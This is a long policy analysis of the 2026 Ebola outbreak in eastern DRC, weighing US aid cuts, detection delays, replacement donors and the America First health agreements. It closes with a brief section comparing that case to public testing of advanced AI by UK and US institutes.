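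Outbreaks after the cuts are a more direct check, and the responses to two in late 2025 went well. The DRC declared an outbreak of Zaire-type Ebola in Kasaï on 4 September 2025, and it ended by December after 64 cases. The other outbreak was of Marburg virus in Ethiopia. The Rift Valley Dispatch's *This Ebola Outbreak Is a Nightmare. Are Aid Cuts to Blame?* describes both responses as surprisingly close to the best possible. Both outbreaks happened in small, isolated communities, and the standard field test works for the Zaire type. The two successes show that the system still worked in some places, but not that the cuts were harmless in Ituri.

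### The case that the cuts delayed detection

American aid to the DRC fell steeply in 2025, though sources disagree about by how much. ISGlobal reports that USAID funding fell from about $1.2 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to $715 million in 2025, and HHS funding from about $33 million to under $10 million. The ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group, says US aid fell from $1.4 billion to $451 million, according to Semafor's *Ebola outbreak prompts scrutiny of Trump cuts*. The totals probably cover different accounts and periods, and none of the figures measures surveillance.

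ISGlobal also emphasizes the timing. USAID spent only $67 million in the DRC in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, compared with a quarterly average of about $300 million the year before. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues write that this steepest phase of the withdrawal immediately preceded the months of undetected spread, though they accept that timing alone proves nothing. But the quarter ended on 30 September, more than four months before the modelled first infection. The Kasaï outbreak, where the response went well, was declared during the same quarter of low spending.

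Testimony about particular activities is more persuasive than the totals. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, says much of its American funding for outbreak preparedness in eastern DRC ended in March 2025. It had to cut back from five health zones in Ituri to two, its country director told NPR in Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak*. Humanitarian workers are often the first to hear about strange deaths in a conflict area, so with fewer of them, a cluster could go unreported for longer.

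Sample handling and transport is the closest match between what USAID used to do and what went wrong in the 2026 outbreak. Ana Bodipo-Mbuyamba, who ran USAID's health office in the DRC from 2018 to 2023, said the agency had trained health workers to store and ship samples. It had also once used humanitarian funds to get a plane that carried samples from remote parts of Ituri towards a laboratory it supported in Goma. In 2026, shipments to Kinshasa ran late, and some samples arrived degraded because they were packed or sent improperly.

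Others describe a broader loss. Dennis Carroll, a former director of a USAID programme on emerging diseases, said the infrastructure the United States had built in the region let it detect outbreaks much faster. Phuong Pham of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health points to USAID's permanent presence in the DRC and its investment in surveillance there. Katharina Hauck, a health economist at Imperial College London, was surprised that the outbreak went unnoticed for so long. She thought a cluster of bleeding illness should have caused major alarm even if the patients tested negative for Ebola. USAID's local partners might have raised that alarm, but The Rift Valley Dispatch, which interviewed her, calls this speculation.

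The American withdrawal from the WHO may also have mattered. The CDC has often helped to analyse samples from such outbreaks, but its incident manager, Satish Pillai, said that the United States heard about this one only on 14 May, a day before the declaration. By then the national laboratory was already testing the samples that would confirm Ebola. Earlier notice could have brought American help during the two weeks of negative tests and slow shipments, but not in March, when nobody had yet recognised the outbreak.

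Some of these witnesses lost their jobs or funding in the cuts, so they have a motive to think their work was valuable, but they also know best what that work involved. Their accounts make it likely that the cuts removed people and services that could have helped, but they can't show that those people would have noticed this outbreak sooner.

### The State Department's denial

The State Department's spokesman, Tommy Pigott, said it was false to claim that closing USAID had hurt the American ability to respond to Ebola. That statement does not address the charge about detection. A senior official did address it, telling CNN's Kent and Hansler in *US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis* that no USAID person or programme in the region would have detected the outbreak or contributed to a system for detecting it.

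One of the administration's critics, a former USAID official who had worked in the DRC, partly supports this. The official told CNN that the agency had no health programmes in Ituri, though it could still have been "the glue" between health officials, charities and donors. This seems to conflict with the IRC's account of American-funded preparedness work in eastern DRC, and with Bodipo-Mbuyamba's story about the plane. The most likely explanation is that the official counted only USAID's health programmes and left out work paid for with humanitarian funds. Bodipo-Mbuyamba said that the plane came out of those funds, and some of the IRC's money may have too. American money could therefore have paid people to watch for disease in Ituri without being part of a USAID health programme.

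Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed the WHO for being "a little late", though he acknowledged that the outbreak had started in a remote part of a country at war. The WHO received its first alert on 5 May, so it can hardly be blamed for the ten weeks before that. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the WHO has blamed medical staff in Ituri for failing to recognise the disease and raise the alarm. The WHO's first notice on the outbreak mentions low suspicion among health workers, as well as other circulating illnesses that can look like early Ebola.

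### What else slowed detection

The best documented cause of delay is the use of the wrong test. The Bunia laboratory tested 20 samples on GeneXpert, a machine that many African countries rely on for Ebola. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* explains that the machine's Ebola cartridge targets only the Zaire type, which had been the main focus of investment in diagnostics for a decade. The negative results were correct for Zaire but misleading about Ebola in general. American cuts in 2025 did not create this gap, and a fully funded network using the same machines would have got the same results.

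It could still have acted on them faster. When a patient who looks like an Ebola case tests negative, the sample should go to a laboratory with broader tests. That step depends on training and transport, which USAID used to support. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) argues that trained staff, reliable sample transport and quick results are as critical as the tests. MacNeil and colleagues had recommended better sample transport and more testing inside affected countries in 2011. Donors and governments did not close the gap for Bundibugyo virus in the 14 years before the cuts.

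Once the emergency began, the WHO and the DRC quickly closed the gap in testing. The WHO listed the first molecular test for Bundibugyo virus for emergency use on 2 July, and the DRC expanded testing from its central laboratories to ten laboratories in the affected provinces, with capacity for more than 2,000 tests a day.

Distance and war made the transport problem worse. Kinshasa is more than a thousand miles from Bunia, and cancelled flights delayed shipments between the two cities. Fighting in Ituri had intensified in the months before the declaration, and the WHO reported that the violence restricted surveillance teams and made it hard to move samples safely. In 2012, investigators sent their samples to Entebbe in Uganda, which is far closer to Ituri than Kinshasa is.

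Mistrust also keeps cases hidden. Many people in eastern DRC have lived through years of violence and have little faith in the authorities, and rumours spread during the outbreak that Ebola isn't real. Families who avoid clinics bury their dead without health workers hearing about it. Aid workers with long-standing local ties can reduce mistrust, so losing them could have made it worse. But mistrust was already severe in 2018–2020, when the United States was paying for much of the response to a large outbreak of Zaire-type Ebola in the same region.

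The effects of these causes are hard to separate from those of the cuts. The test, the distance and the war all made detection depend more on people who could recognise an odd result and get a sample out, and the cuts reduced the number of such people by an unknown amount. The wrong test and poor transport are enough to explain the 15-day delay after the first negative tests, though the cuts may have contributed to the transport problem. There is little evidence for any explanation of the 64 days before the first suspected case, when people watching for disease locally would have helped most.

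### Uganda's quick detection

The virus crossed into Uganda in early May. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases and had declared its outbreak over by the end of August. In the DRC, confirmed cases had reached 7,890 by 23 September, according to *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*.

*Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye et al., 2026) assesses Uganda's performance against the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible authority and seven days to complete early actions such as laboratory confirmation and protection for health workers. In July, 74 people from the health ministry and its partners met for two days to reconstruct what had happened.

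Uganda met all three targets. The earliest infected traveller crossed the border on 8 May, and on 14 May a community leader alerted the country's top health official, so detection took six days. Notification happened the same day, and the early actions were complete two days later. An incident commander was in place within three hours of confirmation. In an earlier study of 41 health events in five countries, only 54 percent met the detection target.

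Uganda faced an easier test than Ituri, because its delay was counted from the day an infected person crossed the border, not from the first human infection. Counted from February, Uganda's delay would have been about as long as the DRC's. Some of the DRC's health zones might also have looked quick if their delays had been counted from the day the virus reached them.

Uganda also had help knowing what to look for. Its officials had heard informally about suspected cases in Ituri before they found their own. Its laboratory confirmed the first case on 15 May, the day the DRC identified the virus. Fifteen of the 20 patients had caught the virus in the DRC, so recent travel from there was an obvious clue for finding many of the cases, one that nobody had in Ituri in March.

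Even so, the first known patient spent three days in a private hospital in Kampala before a community leader, rather than his doctors, raised the alert. Kayiwa and colleagues found that health workers had underestimated the danger because patients mostly had fever and stomach symptoms without obvious bleeding. The WHO attributes the same mistake to staff in Ituri, but Uganda had a peaceful capital, a good laboratory nearby and nearly 20 years of practice with related viruses. The results may also be too favorable, because participants were judging their own work eight weeks after the event.

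Uganda's success is evidence that American cuts did not make failure inevitable, since the administration was reducing health aid there too. Kayiwa and colleagues credit mobile laboratories, response teams and emergency operations centres that the country built up after earlier outbreaks. These belong to Uganda's government and remained when a foreign contract ended. Such a system can limit the damage from an outbreak in a neighbouring country, but it can't find the first cases there.

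### Late detection and later spread

Late detection partly explains the epidemic, but some critics blame all of it on the cuts. Frank Pallone, a Democratic congressman, said that one could "draw a straight line" from the dismantling of American global health work to the outbreak. His claim assumes both that the cuts delayed detection and that the delay caused the epidemic.

Detecting the outbreak three weeks earlier could have greatly improved the odds of controlling it. Mooring and colleagues simulated its spread up to 22 August, assuming health workers isolated different shares of patients from 24 May onwards. With 70 percent of patients isolated, 6 percent of runs passed 10,000 cases if 50 people had died by 24 May, compared with 42 percent if 200 had died. Going from 50 deaths to 200 takes two doublings, or a little over three weeks at the pace in the genome study.

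The quality of the response mattered even more in the model. In runs with 50 deaths by 24 May, isolating 20 percent of patients instead of 70 percent raised the share that exceeded 10,000 cases from 6 to 85 percent. The DRC had confirmed 363 cases by 2 June, about 3 percent of its total six months later, so most people in the official count fell ill after the outbreak was public knowledge.

Responders never caught up with the outbreak. *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the response was missing its targets for alerts, contact tracing, testing, isolation and safe burials. That month, contact tracers had not been following 60 to 70 percent of new patients. In the eight weeks before December, tracers reached 79 to 84 percent of known contacts each week, below the 95 percent target. Some health workers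 went on strike over unpaid wages, and fighting kept teams out of some areas.

The cuts may have weakened this stage too. The IRC said that clinics which once stocked gloves and masks had run out, so responders had to fly in basic equipment. A CDC expert told CNN that the agency was "incredibly short-staffed". But donors promised hundreds of millions of dollars soon after the declaration, which Hauck considered quite a good commitment, though she expected the response to need much more. Trained staff often account for 70 or 80 percent of the cost of such a response, and new money can't produce them in a few weeks. Any harm the cuts did at this stage is a failure of response, however, so these later deaths are not evidence about surveillance.

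### The records that could settle the dispute

Mirugwe knew of no published data showing which surveillance activities, laboratory contracts or field staff in eastern DRC the closure of USAID had interrupted. Without that data, the argument rests on national aid totals and the memories of people who worked there. Most of the records needed are routine, and several probably exist.

The most useful evidence would be a list of American-funded activities by health zone, with the date each one ended. The IRC cut its work in Ituri from five zones to two, and it must know which three it left. If Mongbwalu or Rwampara was among them, the case against the cuts becomes much stronger. If the IRC never worked in either, or still had staff there in February 2026, its cutbacks explain little. The list would also show whether the State Department official was right that nobody with American funding in the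 area could have helped.

Health zones log the unusual illnesses and deaths that clinics and community workers report. To test whether surveillance weakened, researchers could compare the number of these alerts before and after March 2025 in zones that lost American support and zones that kept it. A sharp drop only in the first group would be good evidence that the cuts contributed. Researchers would need to account for the fighting, because aid organisations may have left the most dangerous zones first, and reports from those zones might have fallen even without the cuts.

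Shipping records could do the same for the laboratory stage. They should give the dates each sample was collected, sent and received, and its condition on arrival. Comparing shipments from Ituri in 2024 with those in April and May 2026 would show how many of the 15 days after the first negative tests were due to slower transport. It would also show whether suspicious negative samples were routinely sent to Kinshasa when USAID was helping to pay.

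Finally, laboratories could retest any blood they have kept from the unexplained clusters of March and April, and from patients in Ituri whose deaths were attributed to malaria or typhoid. A positive sample from March would give the outbreak a firmer start date and identify a clinic that treated an Ebola patient without recognizing the disease. Investigators could then ask who worked at that clinic in 2024, who paid them, and whether they were still there when the patient came in.

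## Who replaced American funding, and on what terms

Other governments had almost 16 months to replace the American money before laboratories confirmed Ebola in Ituri in May 2026. They replaced a small part of it, while several were cutting their own aid. The largest new offer of health funding for poorer countries came from the US government, on terms quite different from USAID's.

### Higher fees and new gifts

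Four months after Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, the other members approved a 20 percent increase in membership fees. They had been planning gradual increases since 2022, with Germany leading the effort, according to *The Impact of US Policy on Global Health*, an article from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The increase was therefore not simply a response to the American exit, though members could have abandoned it once the biggest contributor decided to leave.

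The increase should bring the WHO about $89 million more a year from its remaining members. American fees and donations had averaged about $680 million a year, so this replaces roughly 13 percent of the lost funding. The increase is worth somewhat more to the WHO than the same amount in donations, because fees come without a donor's restrictions.

China pledged another $500 million. If it pays over five years, it will give $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what the United States used to give voluntarily. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung expects Chinese contributions to reach the former American level, but on these figures that could be true only of mandatory fees. China is even less likely to replace USAID. Its foreign assistance was about $3.5 billion in 2024, compared with $63.3 billion from the United States, and 85 percent of its development finance consists of loans, which district laboratories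 have no revenue to repay.

*Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that Germany has become the WHO's largest government contributor since the American exit. Most German support comes without restrictions on its use, unlike the American donations. The Netherlands announced new contributions to the WHO in November 2026, but allAfrica (2026) gave no amount in its report, so nobody can yet compare them with the funding gap. allAfrica also reported that other governments were hoping the US midterm elections would bring American funding back. Governments that expect this have a reason to make small, temporary gifts and put off larger commitments.

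Philanthropies kept parts of some networks running, such as the measles laboratories and the household surveys, but with only a few million dollars a year. Foundations gave far more to Gavi, an international fund that buys vaccines for poorer countries. The Gates Foundation pledged it $1.6 billion for 2026 to 2030. By September 2025 Gavi had raised more than $9 billion of its $11.9 billion target without American support, from a record number of donors, according to Think Global Health. Of the large funds, Gavi came closest to the broad coalition of modest contributors that Stone and colleagues' model predicts, but it was still nearly $3 billion short. Its donors can also count the children they help to vaccinate, while the benefit of detecting an outbreak early is much harder to measure.

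### Why other donors cut their aid too

Other countries gave less in 2025, although the simplest model of free riding predicts that they would give somewhat more when the United States left. In that model, countries hold back because somebody else is paying. When that payer leaves, an extra dollar does more good than it did before, so the others give more, though usually not enough to fill the gap.

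Aid from wealthy countries fell by 23.1 percent that year, to $174.3 billion, the largest yearly drop on record, according to OECD figures cited in the World Health Summit's *“America First” Global Health Strategy* (2026). That is a fall of about $52 billion. The United States accounted for more than $35 billion of it, so other donors together cut up to $17 billion. The totals cover all aid, so they don't show what happened to surveillance, but they rule out any general effort by other donors to replace the American money.

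Britain decided in 2025 to cut its aid budget by 40 percent. France, Germany and the Netherlands also announced cuts, citing the need to spend more on defence because of Russia's war in Ukraine. The American exit may have made health aid more valuable to these governments, but at the same time the war made it harder to fund. They might have cut even more if the United States had stayed, but there is no way to observe that.

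Lack of money seems to be only part of the reason for Germany's cuts to international health funding. The draft federal budget for 2027 raises total spending by 5.9 percent to €555.4 billion but cuts the health ministry's international allocation by €8.5 million, about 0.0015 percent of the budget. Nearly all of the saving comes from a flexible fund for voluntary contributions to the WHO and training in poorer countries, which would shrink by 15.3 percent to €47.3 million. Germany would still pay its mandatory WHO fee in full. Its voluntary support for the WHO's pandemic intelligence centre in Berlin, which it halved a year earlier, would stay at €15 million.

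Some of the European retreat began long before Trump's second term. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues added up French, German and British health aid to five African countries that have had major Ebola outbreaks. That aid averaged $137 million a year from 2012 to 2019 and $95 million from 2020 to 2024, with the steepest fall in 2021. The American exit can't have caused that decline, and the three governments evidently did not reverse it in response.

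Donors' contributions can also depend on one another, which the simplest model leaves out. In November 2025 the United States pledged $4.6 billion to the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, on the condition that other donors give two dollars for every American dollar. Until the others reach $9.2 billion, every two dollars from Europe bring in one more from the United States. If the United States withdraws from such an arrangement, each European dollar achieves less, which gives European governments a reason to cut their contributions. The household surveys worked similarly, though without a formal rule. Other funders added to USAID's money, and some surveys stalled when it disappeared.

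So far, the response to the loss of American funding has been closer to what Kindleberger feared, that no one would take over the leader's role, than to what Snidal hoped, that other states would share it. The main exception is the rise in WHO membership fees, which follows a plan members agreed on while the United States was still paying.

### What Washington offered instead

The U.S. State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (September 2025) sets out how the administration plans to spend the health aid it kept. The administration wants to detect any outbreak with epidemic potential within seven days of its emergence and start a response within 72 hours of detection. It prefers to work through agreements with individual governments and will use international bodies only for limited purposes, such as obtaining surveillance where it can't get an agreement.

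By 19 November 2026, 36 countries, most of them in Africa, had signed bilateral health agreements with the United States, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*. The agreements total at least $26.7 billion, of which recipient governments are to provide about 40 percent. Most run from 2026 to 2030. Through fiscal year 2026, the United States pays the full cost of the medical supplies and frontline health workers it already supports. After that, each government takes over a growing share.

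The Center for Global Development calculates that under this plan, signatory countries will get 58 percent less American funding per year, on average, than in fiscal year 2024. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, compared 18 countries and found final-year cuts ranging from 43 percent to 97 percent, with the largest in Rwanda.

A government that fails to pay its share can also lose American money. Public Citizen's *“America First” Global Health Agreements* shows that penalties range from nothing to two dollars for every dollar missing. Under the harshest version, a country that falls $10 million short loses another $20 million, leaving its health programmes with $30 million less than planned. The U.S. State Department's template, however, makes American payments "subject to the availability of funds".

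The agreements give health ministries more time to plan than USAID's partners, who received only days of notice in 2025. A ministry with a five-year schedule knows roughly how much money it must find each year. But the agreements don't prevent a future administration or Congress from ending the payments early.

### The agreement with the Democratic Republic of the Congo

Under an agreement signed with the DRC on 26 February 2026, the United States is to provide up to $900 million over five years, and the Congolese government is to raise its own health spending by $300 million. *US Speeds up Signing of Bilateral Health Agreements* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that most of the money will go to a national system for surveillance and outbreak response, including laboratories able to detect and investigate an outbreak within seven days. The agreement also covers HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, polio,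 and maternal and child health.

The American part averages $180 million a year, or less than $2 for each of the DRC's more than 100 million people. The Congolese part averages $60 million, or about 60 cents a person, which is a sizeable increase for a government that spent just under $4 a person on health in 2021. Total health spending that year was $21.59 a person, with about 18 percent from the state and nearly 40 percent from foreign donors, according to Devex's sponsored article *DRC nears historic 14.5% Abuja target for health sovereignty*.

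The agreement was signed a week after the median date CDC modellers estimate for the first infection in the Ituri outbreak. The administration had hoped to begin carrying out its agreements in April 2026, but it moved the deadline for detailed plans from March to October, and by 19 November none of the plans was public. The outbreak spread in the gap between the old system and its replacement, so it would be unfair to judge the new agreement by how long detection took in Ituri. The gap resulted from ending one system before the next was ready, and in the DRC it lasted well over a year.

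### The case for the agreements

Defenders of the new approach point out that the old one did not end countries' dependence on American funding. Across the 23 largest American-supported programmes, recipient governments paid only 30 to 40 percent of the costs, and that share had barely changed in five years. Three successive administrations had planned to hand programmes over to local control. The U.S. State Department blames the lack of progress partly on the organisations that ran the programmes, which would lose their contracts if the handover succeeded. Uganda alone had 57 such organisations in 2024, with more than 300 subcontractors.

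The State Department also argues that too little money reached patients. Less than 40 percent of health aid paid for supplies and frontline workers, and the rest went to training, technical advice, management and other overheads. The department cites an analysis by KFF and Boston University which found that countries with more overhead spending had smaller improvements in health. That correlation is weak evidence of waste, since donors may send more advisers where progress is hardest.

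The distinction between frontline work and overhead also fits treatment better than surveillance, because a clinic can hand out pills without a trained epidemiologist but needs one to investigate a cluster of strange deaths. The strategy seems to recognise this. It calls an American training programme for field epidemiologists one of the best investments in outbreak response, and it credits American-supported laboratories and sample transport with helping Uganda detect Ebola in eight days in 2025.

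The State Department promises "clear benchmarks, strict timelines, and consequences for nonperformance", in a statement quoted in Zawya's *US signs health agreements with African nations, warns against nonperformance* (2025). Many African leaders also wanted change. Think Global Health found their response to the closure of USAID strikingly muted, and thought this partly reflected long-standing mixed feelings about foreign aid. Ghana's president, John Mahama, has said that Africa "must no longer be the patient".

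The best argument for national ownership is that a laboratory funded from a government's own budget doesn't close because of an election in another country. Uganda's quick response to Ebola in 2026 relied on state-owned facilities. If the agreements produce more systems like these, surveillance will be less fragile even with less money.

### Can recipient governments afford it?

African governments promised in 2001 to devote 15 percent of their budgets to health, but as of 2024 they were spending about 7 percent on average. Some have increased health funding since the American cuts. Nigeria added $200 million to its health budget, and Ghana raised funding for its national health insurance by 60 percent after removing a cap on the taxes set aside for the program. The World Health Summit commentary treats these countries as exceptions.

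Think Global Health compared countries' commitments in 20 agreements with independent forecasts of their health spending. The commitments of Cameroon, Liberia, Malawi, Nigeria, South Sudan and Uganda grow faster than their forecast spending, while those of Ethiopia, Kenya and several others look manageable. Mozambique promised relatively little, perhaps because its public debt is almost as large as its annual economic output. Botswana agreed to cover 78 percent of its package even though it already spent more than 15 percent of its budget on health and its diamond industry is shrinking.

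Even if every government keeps its promise, the agreements imply that combined American and domestic spending will fall in 11 countries, by nearly 19 percent across the group by 2030. The true effect could be worse, because it is often unclear whether a recipient has promised new money or counted what it was already spending, as KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) notes.

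A finance minister who has to make up the difference will also be tempted to fund clinics before surveillance, because patients complain when medicines run out but not when an epidemiologist isn't hired. The agreements partly guard against this by giving surveillance and laboratories their own budget lines.

### Who gets the samples

The most disputed terms concern blood samples and data. Under the American template, a country would have to send the United States samples and genetic sequences of any pathogen with epidemic potential within five days of detection. The duty would last 25 years, five times as long as the funding. Every country whose terms are public negotiated a shorter period for samples, typically five, seven or ten years, so some will still have to send samples after the American funding ends.

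At least 11 countries, including the DRC, signed separate agreements on samples, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026), which analysed seven of the agreements. The table compares the template with the changes some countries won and with a proposal from African governments. These governments want the WHO's pandemic agreement to include a common system for sharing pathogens and the products made from them. WHO members adopted the pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it can't take effect until they agree on that system.

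| | American template | Changes some countries won | African proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the samples | the US government and partners it picks | little change | the country of origin or a host it chooses |
| Passing samples on | up to 10 outside partners | Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda get notice, but the limit of 10 is gone | registered users, with a code to trace each sample |
| Vaccines and drugs made from them | priority after American needs, at the price Washington pays | Uganda gets access in proportion to its needs | 20% of production in an emergency, half of it free and half at cost |

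The template's promise of vaccines applies only to products based "primarily" on a country's own samples. Since developers often combine material from several places, the United States could argue that no single country qualifies.

Critics see the agreements as a poor bargain between unequal parties. *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (Syam and Munoz Tellez, 2025) argues that the specimen agreement would leave African countries more vulnerable in the next pandemic. Zimbabwe abandoned its talks, and a government spokesman complained that the country would supply the raw material for discoveries with no guarantee of access to the results, and that the United States had not offered to share its own outbreak data in return. Kenya's High Court halted the country's agreement because of concerns about access to patient data. A Kenyan official said the government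 had agreed to test outbreak samples jointly instead of handing them over.

Washington also negotiated for minerals. It signed minerals deals with the DRC and Guinea before signing health agreements with them. Zambia objected to parts of its draft agreement, which tied health funding to mining rights, but signed an agreement in October 2026. Sophie Harman, a professor of international politics at Queen Mary University of London, calls extraction the core principle of the policy.

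The template leaves countries free to share the same samples through the WHO or a public database, so Cullinan goes too far in writing that the aim is to give American companies exclusive access to information on pathogens. Countries also had some power to bargain, as the shorter periods show. The better objection is that the United States would decide who else receives its copies, and most signatories would not learn who does.

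Unfair terms can damage surveillance by leading countries to withhold samples. In December 2006 Indonesia, then the country worst hit by H5N1 influenza, decided to stop sending virus samples to the WHO's influenza network because it had no assurance of getting the vaccines others would make from them. WHO members did not agree on rules for sharing pandemic influenza viruses and the products made from them until 2011. A government that feels cheated by its agreement with Washington could respond the same way, and even a short refusal would matter during an outbreak.

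### The gaps between agreements, and Africa CDC

Separate agreements also leave some countries out. The United States did not offer one to South Africa, and Zimbabwe has only a draft. An outbreak that starts in a country without an agreement can easily spread to one that has signed. Public Citizen found that even the signed texts define cooperation on outbreaks differently, which could make it harder for neighbours to compare data. The strategy allows for international cooperation where a bilateral deal is impossible, but the United States has left the World Health Organization, the body best placed to provide it.

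The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, could fill some of these gaps. *Global Public Health as a Global Public Good* (2026), a paper for Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of government, recommends that regional bodies take on shared surveillance and cross-border outbreak response while the WHO sets standards. Part of this is already happening. The African Union launched a $518 million plan for the 2026 Ebola outbreak, and Uganda sent teams to the DRC to help with surveillance and laboratory work.

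But Africa CDC has little hold over the governments it is meant to coordinate. In late 2025 Zimbabwe spoke for 51 of Africa's 54 countries in support of a global system for sharing pathogens, while several of those countries were negotiating their own deals with Washington, according to Health Policy Watch's *Africa is Stuck Between Global Pathogen-Sharing Talks and Conflicting US Bilateral Agreements*. The DRC signed its deal in February despite warnings from Africa CDC, according to Stratfor's *Kinshasa Signs $1.2B Health Deal With Trump Administration* (2026). Like the donors, these countries had trouble acting together. They could have demanded better terms as a group, since the United States wants samples from all of them, but each faced a shortage of medicines and an offer with a deadline on its own.

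### Emergencies attract money that prevention does not

Donors who wouldn't replace routine funding committed money quickly once people were dying. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues count roughly $1.9 billion in pledges within about six weeks of the WHO's emergency declaration in May 2026, a faster response than in either of the two largest earlier outbreaks. The United States had provided more than $370 million and promised another $500 million. According to KFF, its early funding exceeded what it gave at the same stage of the previous two outbreaks.

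The $1.9 billion figure is too high because it includes the African Union's $518 million plan, which was a fundraising target. Without it, the total is about $1.4 billion. The European Union's €493 million also covers wider health security in the region, and only €84 million of it was immediate funding for the outbreak. In the same July briefing, del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues put emergency financing to date at just over $650 million. The EU-Africa Chamber of Commerce's *Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) Activates Emergency Delivery plan* reports that the Congolese government and Africa CDC later asked donors to release their pledges quickly.

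Even so, the $870 million in American Ebola commitments nearly equals the $900 million that the United States had offered the DRC for five years of routine work on all diseases. European donors have also spent more during outbreaks. French, German and British spending on infectious disease control in the five African countries jumped in 2019, during an earlier Ebola outbreak in the DRC, and then fell back.

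Emergency money also can't buy everything that routine money does. It can pay for a chartered plane or a new test, but it comes too late to pay for disease surveillance three months earlier. KFF's *Is The U.S. Stepping Up In The Fight Against Ebola?* notes that the American response lacked USAID's experts and much of their network of partner organisations.

Politicians may neglect prevention partly because its results are hard to see. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues point out that in a budget, an investment that prevented a crisis looks the same as one that nobody needed. Suppose a surveillance programme costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a major outbreak in its region from 10 percent to 5 percent. If such an outbreak costs $1 billion, the programme saves an average of $50 million a year, five times its cost. Yet the chance of ten years without a major outbreak is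 60 percent with the programme and 35 percent without it, so a decade without one is only weak evidence that the programme works.

Ending it looks even safer, because the following year has a 90 percent chance of being quiet anyway and the minister who made the cut can point to the savings. If an outbreak comes later, a different minister may have to pay for it from an emergency fund, or another country may bear the cost.

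Measuring detection delays would help, because even small outbreaks show whether a system is getting slower. This makes the administration's seven-day target useful. But funding to measure results varies widely between the agreements. Most set aside $10 million for each of two rounds of health outcome surveys, while Liberia's provides $1.5 million a round.

### Whether leaving allows a better design

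Some critics of the WHO see the American exit as a chance to build something better. Bate and Bell (2026) want countries to keep cooperating, and they call permanent disengagement "self-harm". Roger Bate is a fellow of the Brownstone Institute, an American think tank, and David Bell is a former WHO medical officer. They argue that an organisation with permanent emergency staff needs emergencies to justify its budget, so it will be slow to declare them over.

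One proposal would leave disease classification, laboratory standards and the measurement of disease to a broad international body, while national governments would keep emergency powers. Willing states would sign agreements that take effect only when an outbreak passes a set threshold, expire automatically, and require an independent review afterwards. Funding would depend on the measured burden of disease, and more of it would go to national health systems.

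The proposal addresses a real problem with incentives, but somebody has to be counting cases before an outbreak can pass a threshold, and in Ituri the counting failed. Bate and Bell accept the need for data sharing and strong national systems, yet they don't explain who would pay for a laboratory in a country too poor to run one. Funding by disease burden could make that money harder to find. Ebola causes few deaths in most years, so a formula based on past deaths would give little to the surveillance that keeps it rare.

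Each time a temporary agreement expired, governments would also have to renegotiate who pays. Keohane argued for lasting institutions on the grounds that they spare governments this renegotiation. And the WHO's emergency powers are weaker than Bate and Bell suggest. The WHO can declare an emergency and give advice, but governments decide whether to close a border or order a lockdown.

The World Health Summit commentary draws nearly the opposite lesson from the American exit. It calls for a stronger WHO at the centre of the system, a clearer division of work among the many global health agencies, and new sources of money such as a levy on airline tickets or a tax on financial transactions. Either would avoid the yearly search for donors, but governments would have to agree to collect it, and those governments have just been cutting aid.

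There is also a narrower, tactical dispute over whether the United States can influence the WHO more as a member or from outside. Schaefer and Bate (2026), in *How America Can Shape Global Health Without the WHO*, suggest that Washington may have more influence from outside if it sets clear conditions for reform and works with like-minded countries. Bate had earlier argued for staying, warning in a passage quoted by The Dispatch that leaving "risks sacrificing the chance to enact meaningful reforms". He preferred to use American influence to get new leadership at the WHO.

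The results so far are mixed. The WHO roughly halved its top leadership team in 2025, which some American critics had long wanted, but it did so because it had run out of money. Its members went against those critics' wishes on emergency powers, adopting the pandemic agreement while the United States stayed out of the talks. The election of a new Director-General in 2027 will be a better test, and the United States may have no vote in it.

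## What the case implies for government oversight of advanced AI

A few governments now test the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. These tests are a large part of AI oversight, which means the testing, monitoring and investigation of advanced AI by bodies that can inform or constrain its developers. Most countries do no testing and rely on what others publish, much as many countries relied on American money to watch for disease. AI oversight may therefore be another case of fragile provision, in which one provider can withdraw faster than others can replace it.

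### The public bodies that test AI

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models from leading companies, often before their public release. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, based on an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which reports that its American counterpart has $10 million, about one-eighth as much. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

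The institute has no legal right to see a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before its release or that a company will disclose an incident.

The American body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, as the government technology site MeriTalk reported. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, and companies may supply model versions with reduced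 safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

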